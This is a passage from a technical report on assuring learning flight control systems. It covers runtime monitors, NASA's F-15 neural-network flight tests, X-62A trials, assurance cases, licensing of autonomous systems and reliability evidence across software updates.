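The reply works for the fallback controller but not for the monitor, which has to detect when the network has identified the wrong strip of tarmac. Fenn and colleagues observe that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, and that a level A argument requires the monitor to detect every failure of the learned part in all operating conditions. Even the combined runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested missed about half of the errors. Reserve power also limits how often the aircraft can climb away. A drone with 8 minutes of reserve power that needs 4 minutes per circuit can try again only twice before it has to land.

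### Hazards that nobody wrote down

A monitor protects only against the hazards its designers listed. A delivery drone could stay inside its permitted area and avoid every obstacle while carrying medicine to the wrong hospital. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this kind of failure in a driving simulator by injecting random faults into the high-level commands. Monitoring the vehicle's physical safety was not enough to keep it on its mission, so the framework also checks the high-level commands.

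Designers can add monitors at several levels, from the control surfaces up to the flight plan, but the monitors may then disagree. If a drone is about to hit the ground and cross a fence at the same time, a simple rule is to avoid the ground first and accept the breach. A combined system might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would take more work to develop. The Air Force has taken this combined approach with a system that handles terrain and other aircraft together, which Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, calls the first of its kind. Adding monitors still leaves some hazards uncovered, and damage to the aircraft can make existing limits wrong. If a failing motor halves the example drone's braking to 2 m/s², it needs 110 metres to stop, so a threshold of 102 metres is no longer safe.

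### Fallbacks that cause harm

An overcautious fallback controller can itself be a hazard. A drone that stops and hovers whenever a monitor triggers may block another aircraft's path or run down its own battery, and one that lands immediately may come down on a road.

Suppose a monitor falsely triggers an emergency landing on one flight in 100, and each emergency landing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone. False alarms then injure someone once in 100,000 flights. If the learner without a monitor would injure someone once in a million flights, the drone is safer without the monitor. To make this comparison, the team needs some estimate of how safe the learner is, which runtime assurance was supposed to make unnecessary.

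Auto GCAS avoids much of this because its designers restricted when it may act. It does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow to complete the manoeuvre. The pilot can also interrupt it. A drone has no pilot on board to overrule a bad intervention, so its designers have to decide in advance how to handle such cases.

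## Flight testing a learning system

With a monitor and a fallback controller in place, engineers can fly a learning system before they have proved that it is safe. In flight, the system learns from real sensor data, airflow and pilot inputs, and engineers can compare the result with their simulations. They have to plan the order of the tests, because what the system learns in one manoeuvre can change how it flies the next.

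Two American programmes have flight-tested learning systems. The neural network on NASA's modified F-15 learned in flight, while engineers trained the software for the US Air Force's X-62A on the ground and changed it between flights.

### NASA's learning F-15

NASA first flew a neural network that had already finished learning. In flights that ended in April 1999, the network gave the controller estimates of the aircraft's stability and its response to the controls, according to Tech Briefs. NASA later flew a version that learned online, as Williams reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*. Engineers can check estimates of stability and control response fairly directly by comparing them with known values for the healthy aircraft.

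The second generation, which flew in 2006, produced no such estimates. Its learning rule adjusted the controller to reduce the tracking error without working out what had caused the error. It used three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, with 23 weights in total. Each network multiplied its inputs by its weights and added the results to produce a correction. The rule updated each weight w 80 times a second, using the rate of change

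w' = −G(U·b + L·|U|·w)

where b is the input for that weight, U is an error signal and G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weight back towards zero, like the damping term in the one-gain controller, but more strongly when the error is large.

The team also limited the weights and gave the learning inputs dead bands to filter out small errors. It chose the dead bands by simulating a healthy aircraft flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres and adding 20% to the resulting errors.

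### Verification by limiting the network's signals

The F-15's flight control system had four redundant channels and no mechanical backup, but the learning rule ran on a single separate computer. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) lists the flight control computers as level A and the learning computer as level B. Because no second computer checked the learning computer, the team assumed that it could send an extreme command at any moment and hold it, a failure called a hardover.

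The team tried to prove stability using Lyapunov methods, but Burken and Larson call the result "not conclusive". In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues point out that a general proof for this type of controller shows that the tracking error and weights stay bounded. But a bound can be too loose to protect an aircraft's structure. The team therefore based its verification on limiting the signals that the learning computer could send to the flight controls.

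The pilots would accept a jolt of no more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight when the network disconnected. Structural loads also had to stay within 80% of the design limit.

Fixed limits on the aircraft's motion could not guarantee this. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the sideways acceleration was also unacceptable but never reached the monitor's limit.

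### The floating limiter

The team's solution was a floating limiter, which restricts how far and how fast the network's command can move in one direction. It works like this:

1. The limiter places a window around the network's command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as it likes.
2. The window moves to keep the command at its centre, but only at a limited speed.
3. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the limiter slows it to the window's speed, stops the learning and starts a timer.
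4. If the command stays at the edge until the timer runs out, the limiter disconnects the network.
5. If the command crosses a fixed outer limit, the limiter disconnects the network immediately.

After a disconnection, the aircraft returned to conventional control over one second.

For pitch, where the network commanded an angular acceleration, Larson and colleagues give a window setting of 52 degrees per second squared and an outer limit of 300. After a stabilator had been locked at its trimmed position for a few seconds, the window could move by 90 each second, and the timer lasted 0.10 seconds. If 52 is the distance from the centre of the window to its edge, a hardover could add 52 at once and another 9 before the network disconnected. A slower correction could use the full 300 if it took more than about 3 seconds to reach it.

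In one simulated hardover, vertical acceleration peaked at about 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it. Level flight is 1 g, so the change with the limiter was about 1.5 g, within the pilots' limit.

The limiter had to be tight before a failure and looser afterwards, so that the network could then make large corrections. The team used different window speeds before the failure, for the first 3 seconds after it, and from then on. It chose the speeds according to the type and size of the failure, which it knew because it had inserted the failure itself. An aircraft in service would first have to detect and identify the damage.

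Burken and Larson report that the limiter disconnected the network 14 times. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report a few disconnections during aggressive flying but no nuisance trips with normal piloting. These disconnections tested the return to conventional control in real flight. They are less informative about protection from a hardover, for which the evidence comes from simulation.

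### Keeping structural loads within limits

A locked control surface forces the other surfaces into unusual positions, which can overload part of the structure. Burken and Larson describe a monitor that modeled the loads at 40 locations on the aircraft and was designed to disconnect the network if any load exceeded its design limit. But Bomben and colleagues explain that the loads model needed more memory than the flight control processor had, so the team used it to predict loads before each flight and to monitor them from the control room.

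For the 2006 flights, the team chose only manoeuvres whose worst predicted load was within 70% of the design limit. Loads in flight mostly stayed below that level, though a few on the ailerons reached 84%. Engineers also had to adjust the model's limits after comparing them with measured loads. With an onboard monitor, each adjustment would have required changing the flight control software and doing more testing.

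To clear a manoeuvre for flight with a later version of the network, Larson and colleagues simulated the manoeuvre repeatedly, with the hardover half a second later in each run. A 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. If the load in any run exceeded 80% of the design limit, they flew the manoeuvre only if new simulations with recorded pilot inputs gave a lower load.

### The order of the flights

The team simulated two kinds of failure in software. One locked the left stabilator, half of the horizontal tail, either at its trimmed position or 2 or 4 degrees from it. The other changed the feedback to the canards, which normally move with the angle of attack. Multiplying this feedback by a number below 1 made the aircraft less stable in pitch, and multiplying it by a negative number moved the canards the wrong way. Under NASA's plan, set out in *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*,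 pilots tried each failure in a simulator first.

Bomben and colleagues describe the order of the flights:

1. Fly the new controller with learning off and no failure.
2. Switch learning on, still with no failure.
3. Alter the canard feedback, starting with the mildest change.
4. Lock the stabilator.

The pilots first checked the jolt when the failure began and when they switched the system off, starting in level flight and then during turns and rolls. To judge how well the aircraft handled with a failure, they then flew the same tasks with no failure, with the failure alone, and with the failure and learning on. In some cases they repeated the task after a few sharp pitch movements to train the network.

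Selecting a failure and switching on the network took up to 14 switch and button presses. Control room staff approved each selection beforehand and checked it afterwards. The software allowed about 450 configurations, but the team tested only a small subset.

### Handling with and without learning

Pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings below 4 count as level 1, the best of three levels of handling, and a 7 falls in level 3. The team aimed to improve handling by one level during a simulated failure. The table gives the ratings for holding a precise position in formation.

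| Simulated failure | Pilot | Learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canard feedback multiplied by −0.5 | A | 3 | 2 |
| Canard feedback multiplied by −0.5 | B | 4 | 2 |
| Stabilator locked at trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Stabilator locked at trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Stabilator locked 2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| Stabilator locked 2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
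| Stabilator locked 4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| Stabilator locked 4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Learning helped with the canard failure and did not harm the handling of the healthy aircraft. With the stabilator locked, it gave no consistent improvement, and Pilot B twice experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other.

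Results were also mixed when the pilots tracked another aircraft through a 3 g turn. With the stabilator 4 degrees from trim, Pilot A's rating for moving onto the target improved from 5 to 4 with learning on, and to 3 after the training manoeuvres. With the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, Pilot B's rating for precise tracking in pitch worsened from 2.5 to 6.

The pilots also adapted during the tests. Pilot A rated precise tracking 5 the first time they flew with the locked stabilator and 3 on a later flight, with the network off both times. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) explain that the pilots had unconsciously begun moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This made the network's benefit harder to measure and may have affected what the network learned, because pitch and roll now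 changed together. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have not practised on the smaller failures.

### Different learned states for nearly the same failure

Once retrimmed, the aircraft responded to small control movements in almost the same way at all three stabilator positions. The six formation runs with learning on therefore tested nearly the same failure with six different learning histories, only two of which led to the roll oscillation.

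Bosworth and Williams-Hayes looked for the cause by taking the weights recorded at the end of each run and holding them fixed in a linear model of the aircraft. In one of the bad runs, the main cause was a weight of 0.33 that fed roll commands into pitch. Setting it to zero made the roll response look normal again but increased the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled. Changing a different weight from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 restored the roll response with no apparent drawback.

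The learning rule had not made that change because the roll error, even during the oscillation, stayed within the dead band and was too small to affect the weight. The dead band was meant to make the network ignore unimportant errors, but it also made the network ignore an important one. Without the recorded weights, the engineers would have known that the pilot disliked the aircraft but might not have found out why.

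### Stability margins and weights that kept changing

In Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, the benefit from learning is clearer for stronger canard failures. An unstable aircraft needs feedback to stay under control, so too little gain can be as dangerous as too much. The table shows the delay margin and how far the gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable, both calculated from Bosworth's measurements.

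| Canard multiplier | Possible fall in gain, learning off | Learning on | Delay margin, learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 0.24 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 0.24 s | 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 0.21 s | 0.22 s |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 0.15 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not flown | 0.12 s | Not flown |

For the worst failure flown both with and without learning, learning more than doubled the permitted fall in gain and increased the delay margin. For the mildest, it slightly reduced the delay margin.

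These figures apply to a system with the weights fixed at their average values during the measurement, but the weights were still changing. To measure the margins, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at steadily increasing frequency, which caused some of the largest changes in the weights. At high frequencies, the aircraft could not keep up with the stick, and the learning rule treated the lag as an error to correct.

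With the multiplier at −1.5, the pilot repeated the measurement without resetting the weights, which kept changing until one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely than before, but its gain had risen, which reduced the stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that further learning of this kind could eventually excite vibrations in the structure. In the earlier example of the drifting gain, tracking also improved while the stability margin got worse.

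### The redesigned network

NASA then built and flew an improved version. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues trace much of the trouble to an input containing the same error that drove the learning. The weight on that input tended to grow in one direction, even when the error was small, and time delays made this worse. The new version removed the input, used one dead band for each axis instead of one for each weight, slowed the learning during large commands, and made the weights decay slightly at every update.

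With the stabilator locked at trim, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without learning, 5 with the original network and 3 with the new one. When the pilot rolled from side to side, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees per second without learning to 7 with the new network. Burken and colleagues say they would need more data to rate the original network definitively. Recording enough data to diagnose a poor flight was still valuable, because it let the team correct specific faults in the learning rule instead of just slowing the learning.

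### The X-62A

The X-62A's software agents are learned systems. They first controlled the aircraft's flight path in December 2022, and the team then retrained them daily and reprogrammed them overnight, according to The Washington Times (2024). Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), an Air Force press account, reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

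Engineers can test each version before it flies, but a good flight by one version is only indirect evidence about the next. To relate results across versions, they can begin every flight with the same short set of manoeuvres and compare the aircraft's response with its response under the previous version.

The tests built up to dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents flew defensive manoeuvres first and offensive ones later, including nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off but never had to during the dogfights. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered the last 2,000 feet in just over a second. Engineers therefore could not count on a late intervention by the safety pilot, who had to judge the geometry well before the closest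 point.

Flights on this aircraft have also revealed differences from simulation, such as the actuator behaviour in the Guardrails tests described earlier. The quality of information about other aircraft differs too, because simulated targets have only the errors that engineers give them, whereas a real infrared sensor may lose its target behind a cloud.

A later series of flights addressed this with live sensor data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (4 August 2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. An infrared sensor tracked a live T-38 jet, and the agent used the data to fly the X-62A into position. The Air Force finished the tests in April 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that a parallel programme tested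 safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator.

Lockheed Martin took three months to integrate the agents with the aircraft and test them on the ground. The company, which built the agents, does not report how many attempts failed. Even if all 27 intercepts came from one fixed version with no failures, the failure rate could be as high as about 11% by the 3/n rule.

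### When to freeze or reset the learning

A team should freeze the learned values while it measures a property such as the delay margin, because the measurement can otherwise change them, as it did on the F-15. The team also needs flights with learning on.

Resetting the values between test points makes the points comparable. Suppose the farm drone's pitch gain is correct when the gain multiplied by the elevator's effectiveness equals 1. If the team cuts the effectiveness by 20% in software, the correct gain rises from 1.00 to 1.25. At the permitted 0.02 per second, the drone needs at least 12.5 seconds of learning to reach it. If the drone has just adapted to a 10% cut and nobody resets it, it starts at 1.11 and needs only about 7 seconds, so the test would make its response to sudden damage look much faster than it is.

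A system in service is not reset before every gust, so the team should also repeat some test points without resetting it. If the gains keep changing when the drone repeats the same manoeuvre, the learning has not settled. The team should also reset the system after a software change, because old weights may have a different effect in the new version. After a monitor disconnects the learner, the team should save the learned values for analysis and reset them before the next test.

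### Recording a learned state

To reproduce a learned state, engineers need its values at the start of the flight, every input to the learning rule, the times when learning started and stopped, and the exact software version and settings. If the rule uses random numbers, they also need the seed.

The F-15's learning computer saved a set of network signals whenever the network was engaged, and it logged each mode change. Separate configuration files held the gains, dead bands and weight limits. The flight computers checked that their copy of the safety settings was intact and would not engage the research system if it was not.

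Recording every weight takes little storage for a small network. At 4 bytes per weight and 80 updates a second, the F-15's 23 weights would fill about 26 megabytes an hour. A network with a million weights would fill more than a terabyte an hour. For a network that large, engineers can record the starting weights and the inputs, then rerun the learning rule on the ground to recover the later weights. They should also save all the weights every few minutes during the flight to check that the replay matches.

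Small rounding differences can make a replay inaccurate. Larson and colleagues found that test results from the aircraft's hardware never exactly matched those from the original design software, because the data link reduced 64-bit numbers to 16 bits. Engineers should therefore record the inputs as the learning computer receives them, rather than as the sensors send them.

### Stopping criteria and a plan for the farm drone

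A test team can stop the learning, disconnect the learner or end the test. The floating limiter did the first two automatically, and the F-15's pilots had three ways to disengage the system themselves. Most stopping criteria are based on the aircraft's behavior and condition, such as its height, acceleration and structural loads. A learning system also needs criteria for its internal values, because these may start to go wrong while the aircraft is still flying well.

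In a simulator test of the F-15's redesigned network with no failure, four of the yaw weights kept growing throughout. The team judged the result acceptable because the weights stayed small and disconnecting the network caused little yaw. That was reasonable for a short research flight. A system meant to learn for months would need a criterion for the weights' growth as well as their size, because weights that keep growing will eventually become large.

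For the farm drone, the team might plan the following stages. The figures are invented, and the ranges come from the permitted-change statement above.

| Stage | Gains and learning | Stop the test if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both gains fixed at 1.00 | The response differs from simulation by more than 10% |
| 2 | Gains fixed at each corner of the range, from 0.80 to 1.40 | An oscillation lasts more than 3 seconds |
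| 3 | Return from each corner to the approved gains | The drone loses more than 5 metres of height |
| 4 | Learning on, healthy drone | Either gain moves by more than 0.05 |
| 5 | Learning on, elevator effectiveness cut by 10%, 20% and 30%, with a reset each time | The pitch gain settles more than 0.05 from its predicted value |
| 6 | The 20% cut repeated five times without a reset | The gain is still moving in one direction after the third repeat |

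Stages 2 and 3 come before any learning because they test the worst gains the drone could reach and its recovery from them. The 30% cut in stage 5 is deliberately too large for the drone to correct fully. That would take a gain of 1.43, but the limit is 1.40, so the gain should stop there and the drone should remain slightly sluggish. If the drone instead starts to oscillate at the limit, the team will find the problem at a safe height.

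The team also has to allow enough flying time for the system to learn. If the turning-rate error exceeds the learning threshold a fifth of the time, the 12.5 seconds of learning needed for a 20% cut will take about a minute of flying.

### What a few expert flights cannot show

The F-15's crew had selected the failure themselves, so they knew it was coming. They were test pilots who had practised in a simulator, and the network's weights were monitored from a control room during the flights. An ordinary pilot whose aircraft suddenly rolled might make larger and faster movements, and the network would then learn something different. A few flights by experts give little idea of how much pilots' responses might vary.

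The flight tests also covered few conditions. All the 2006 handling ratings came from 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The simulated failures left the airframe intact, whereas real damage can also change the aircraft's weight, drag and strength. The team ruled out larger stabilator failures because the jolt would have been too great if the system had disconnected. Bomben and colleagues write that the design needed a lot of tuning in the simulator, which "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

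The number of learning histories is small too. Two of the six formation runs with a locked stabilator produced a serious roll problem. Even if the six had been a random sample, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Both bad runs came from the same pilot, so we can infer even less about pilots in general.

Flight tests are most likely to miss slow changes. A typical formation run lasted less than two minutes, far too short to reveal the kind of gain drift described earlier.

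## Granting permission to operate and renewing it after change

By the end of flight testing, a team may have a stability proof, thousands of simulated flights, a tested monitor and a few dozen real flights. The team can't simply add these results together, because each concerns a different property under different assumptions. Someone still has to decide whether the aircraft may enter service, and decide again when the aircraft changes.

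### Assurance cases

A standard such as DO-178C prescribes the evidence an applicant must produce but leaves mostly unwritten why that evidence is enough. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, argues that this works in slow-moving fields, where standards can incorporate lessons from earlier systems. Adaptive controllers have few predecessors, so Rushby proposes that the applicant write an assurance case (also called a safety case), which sets out the safety claims, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims.

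Rushby concedes that a large argument can look plausible and still contain flaws. Writing the argument in a form that automatic solvers can check partly addresses this problem. Solvers can detect a missing step, but they cannot verify that a sensor is as accurate as assumed.

Engineers can also derive the monitors from the argument's assumptions. If one assumption is that the elevator responds within a certain time, a monitor can check this in flight and switch on the adaptive controller when the assumption fails. Rushby thinks regulators might be able to certify such a trigger, which is more hopeful than the remark quoted earlier that an automatic switch would be impossible to certify.

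A monitor may be simple enough to contain no faults. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby describes a theory for combining such a monitor with a learner, in which the chance of an unsafe failure is at most the learner's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the monitor has a fault. If the learner gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the team is 99% sure that the monitor is faultless, the combined rate is at most one unsafe failure in 100,000 hours. That figure is an average over the team's uncertainty. If the monitor does have a fault, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000 hours.

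### A small case for the farm drone

Suppose the farm drone's team wants to claim that the drone loses control at most once in 100,000 flight hours of crop surveys. Its case might look like this, with invented percentages for the chance that each supporting claim is false.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Chance false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gains stay between 0.80 and 1.40 | Review and tests of the limiting code | A memory fault could alter a stored gain | 1% |
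| The drone flies safely with any pair of gains in that range | 7,605 simulated runs, and flights at the corners of the range | A dangerous pair may lie between grid points | 2% |
| The drone stays stable while the gains move | Stability analysis and measured delay margins | The equations may leave out something important | 3% |
| The monitor restores the approved gains in time | Tests with hostile commands | The monitor and the controller share a sensor | 2% |
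| The operator keeps the drone within its operational design domain | Weighing and an ice check before take-off | People skip checks | 2% |

The doubts add up to 10%, so the team can be at least 90% confident that all five claims are true, even if the doubts are connected. But the main claim could still be false if the table leaves something out. For example, no row covers batteries, and a drone with perfect gains will still crash if its battery gets cold and loses power. Reviewers should therefore spend much of their time looking for missing rows.

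They should also ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false, as *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends. A simulator with perfect sensors cannot reveal the gain drift described earlier, so a pass there should not reduce the doubt about drift. Suppose the team instead runs long simulations with faulty sensors, which would expose a drift problem nine times in ten. If the 3% doubt is entirely about drift, a pass reduces it to about 0.3%.

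### Licensing a system as a pilot

An examiner tests a pilot by watching the pilot fly, without checking how the pilot's brain works. The authorities then issue a licence that they can restrict, extend or withdraw. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016) applies this idea to machines. Tate, Grier and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organisation, wrote it in a project for the US Air Force.

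A licence can limit the missions and environments in which the system operates. Tate and colleagues point out that the conditions attached to a formal proof can readily become such limits. If a proof holds only in winds of up to 8 metres per second, the licence is valid only in those winds. They also want evidence of how a system makes its decisions, not just which decisions it makes, and they expect most learning systems to need continuous certification.

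In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, another IDA team (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) divides a decision into perception, reasoning and selection. Suppose a drone with a low battery lands on a farm road. It may have failed to detect the road, or detected it but wrongly predicted that no vehicle would come. It may also have predicted a vehicle correctly but given more weight to saving its battery. The landing looks the same in each case, but each fault needs a different repair.

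To tell the faults apart, engineers have to record the drone's map of its surroundings, its predictions and the score it gave each option. Sparrow and colleagues describe instruments for recording these as an open challenge, and they note that some AI systems don't divide cleanly into the three stages. They also say that systems with a few sensors and simple thresholds pose no new testing problem. The farm drone's two-gain controller is closer to those simple systems than a network that plans its own route is.

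### Turning a pilot's qualification into requirements

Costello (2020), a US naval officer, tried to make the comparison with pilots precise in a doctoral study, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*. The US Navy clears an aircraft on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it. The commanding officer who qualifies that pilot is trusting the pilot's judgement in abnormal conditions, and such judgement is hard to write as a software requirement.

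Costello chose one task, landing a helicopter in a confined area, and broke down what a qualified pilot does into basic requirements. A theorem prover, a program for checking mathematical proofs, then helped to check the resulting specification. One rule is that a landing zone is invalid if its wind or elevation is outside the limits. A further protocol has eight yes-or-no assessments, which give 256 possible outcomes, few enough to list in full.

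Costello also analysed flight tests of an autonomous helicopter system on this task. The system could land under controlled conditions, but it could not complete the task in conditions that the testers had not anticipated, where a pilot would use judgement. The written requirements were still useful because they showed which parts of the task engineers could check, but they did not cover the judgement that the commanding officer had been trusting.

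Costello proposed a way to measure one part of that judgement. A pilot needs to know where other aircraft are, and an autonomous system locates them less accurately as its sensors degrade. Costello simulated 729 combinations of errors in a radar and an infrared sensor and fitted equations that predict the resulting error in another aircraft's estimated position. A regulator could then set a maximum position error, above which the system may not make the decision.

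### What a pilot's test takes for granted

A flying test samples only a little of what a candidate can do. If a candidate flies 20 manoeuvres without a mistake, the result alone is compatible with a failure rate of about 14% per manoeuvre. Examiners can accept so small a sample because they can assume that a person who avoids a parked truck will also avoid a parked tractor, and because they know how earlier candidates who passed went on to fly. A new machine has no such record, and it may fail in situations where no person would. Sparrow and colleagues therefore hold that testers must explicitly check for failures that human training and common sense normally prevent.

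Defenders of licensing can reply that engineers can examine a machine far more thoroughly than they can examine a person, because they can copy it, run 10,000 tests overnight, replay an emergency with one detail changed and record its internal values. This is a good reply for abilities that somebody thinks to test, but a weaker one for the rest, as Costello's helicopter showed. A machine's first licence should therefore be much narrower than a pilot's.

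The number of copies in service also matters. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. A hundred copies of one network share the same weaknesses, unlike a hundred pilots who have passed the same test. If the copies keep learning separately, they become less alike, but examining one then provides less evidence about the others.

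### Four ways to handle a change

After a change, the team can repeat the whole assessment. This gives the best evidence about the new version, but it is slow, and an operator may have to keep flying a version with a known fault until the assessment is finished.

Regression testing is quicker. The team runs a stored set of cases on each new version and compares the results with the old ones. However, the set may not include the conditions in which a new version fails. If the version fails in 1% of conditions, 200 randomly chosen cases have a 13% chance of missing the problem. If engineers retrain the system whenever it fails a stored case, the set gradually becomes training data, so they should hold back some cases that they never use for repairs.

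Airbus' patent *Aircraft control system*, which builds on a 2021 British application, describes an aircraft that tests its own neural network. A test module stores sets of inputs with their expected outputs. The designers choose the inputs so that together they use every weight in the network. While the network is not controlling the aircraft, the module runs it on these inputs. If any output does not match, the module removes the network's authority and a backup can take over.

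The patent addresses memory corruption, since radiation at high altitude can flip a stored bit and change a weight. It does not cover learning, and its method would not transfer easily to a controller that learns. Suppose the farm drone's pitch gain is 1.00 and a stored input should produce 2.0 degrees of elevator. Once learning has properly raised the gain to 1.10, the output is 2.2 degrees, and an exact comparison would disconnect a healthy controller. The team could accept anything from 1.6 to 2.8 degrees, the range that the permitted gains produce, but then a flipped bit that moved the gain from 1.00 to 1.30 would also pass.

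Limits approved in advance suit changes that are too frequent to review one by one. The drone's permitted-change statement lets the gains vary within a set range without approval of each new value. This approval is valid only while its assumptions remain true. For example, mounting a heavier camera further forward changes the drone's balance, so the team has to check the range again.

In recurrent certification, the operator brings the system back for periodic checks, as pilots do. The interval between checks determines how long a harmful change can go unnoticed. If a drone flies 100 hours a month and is checked every six months, a harmful change that occurs at a random time will persist for an average of 300 flight hours before the next check. As with snapshots in simulation, the operator can add a check whenever the learned values have changed by a set amount.

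### When updates come faster than evidence

Suppose a regulator requires 95% confidence that the farm drone fails less than once in 1,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, the operator needs about 3,000 failure-free hours. A fleet of 20 drones, each flying 100 hours a month, logs 2,000 hours a month. If the operator installs an update every month, no version reaches the target. If the operator installs one every two months, each version reaches the target after a month and a half and flies for only two more weeks before it is replaced.

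After a year of monthly updates, the fleet may have 24,000 failure-free hours across 12 versions. If the operator treats all 12 versions as one system, the upper limit on the failure rate is one per 8,000 hours, but this assumes that the updates changed nothing important. Counting only the latest version's hours raises the limit to one per 667 hours and discards 11 months of experience.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this can reasonably be called too strict. Even a small change can make a system much less reliable, but this is rare, so the old evidence is still relevant after a change. It is less relevant than before, though, and it is difficult to work out by how much.

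### Conservative Bayesian inference

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before seeing the data, then updates those probabilities using the data. Few assessors can justify such a detailed starting point. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable starting point consistent with those beliefs.

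The farm drone's assurance case gave 90% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in 100,000 hours. The least favourable starting point puts the whole 90% at exactly that rate and the other 10% just above the regulator's limit of one in 1,000. A much worse drone would soon give itself away by failing, while a drone just over the limit can easily pass a short test. After n failure-free hours, the confidence that the drone meets the limit is

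0.9e^(−n/100,000) / (0.9e^(−n/100,000) + 0.1e^(−n/1,000))

This reaches 95% after about 755 hours, which the fleet flies in 11 days. The calculation excludes hours flown by earlier versions, but it requires the team to justify its 90% confidence again for each version, which depends on how much of the old assurance case still applies.

To use the earlier hours as well, the assessor needs a further belief, which is how likely the new version is to be no worse than the old one. Suppose the team is 95% confident of this, and 90% confident that each version meets the design goal of one failure in 100,000 hours. If each flight hour counts as one independent trial, the formula that Salako and colleagues derive gives these results:

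| Failure-free hours on the old version | Hours needed on the new version |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 261 |
| 4,600 | 169 |
| 24,000 | 355 |

A month of flying with the old version therefore saves about 500 hours of testing with the new one. In the last row, more good experience surprisingly leads to a longer test, because the stated beliefs don't rule out an excellent old version followed by a poor new one. As the old version's record grows, so does the chance that it was excellent, and in the least favourable case the update did harm exactly when the old version was excellent. An assessor who has good grounds to rule that case out should add this to the stated beliefs.

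The result also depends heavily on the team's 95% confidence that the update is no worse than the old version. At 80% confidence, the formula requires 894 hours on the update after 2,000 hours on the old version. That is more than the 755 hours required with no earlier flying, so the old record doesn't reduce the hours needed.

### Grounds for calling an update no worse

Salako and colleagues list several kinds of support. Engineers may have removed a known fault, and the remaining doubt then depends on how often similar repairs have made things worse. They may have added an independent monitor, so that the new version can hardly fail in any situation where the old one would not have. Or the earlier operation may have included more of the situations that cause failures than the planned service will.

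When a system is retrained monthly, evidence from past updates builds up slowly. By the 3/n rule, the team would need about 60 harmless updates in a row, or five years of releases, to show that fewer than 5% of updates do harm. The team would also have to be able to recognise a harmful update. An update that only tightens a monitor's limits is much easier to justify, provided that the extra interventions are safe.

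*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same software version that the claim covers. It describes using data from earlier versions of a learned component as probably infeasible, because engineers cannot explain what changed inside it. That seems right for a network retrained from scratch, but too strict for a controller with two gains, where engineers can see exactly what changed.

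*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that using the old system's estimated failure rates as the starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. In one example, after 10,000 failure-free demands on the new system, the least favourable estimate of its failure probability is 1.4 in 10,000, but starting from the old system's rates gives about 0.8 in 10,000. If an update turns a fault that often causes failures into one that rarely does, the system has improved, but a test is less likely to reveal the fault, so a failure-free test is weaker evidence than it would have been for the old system.

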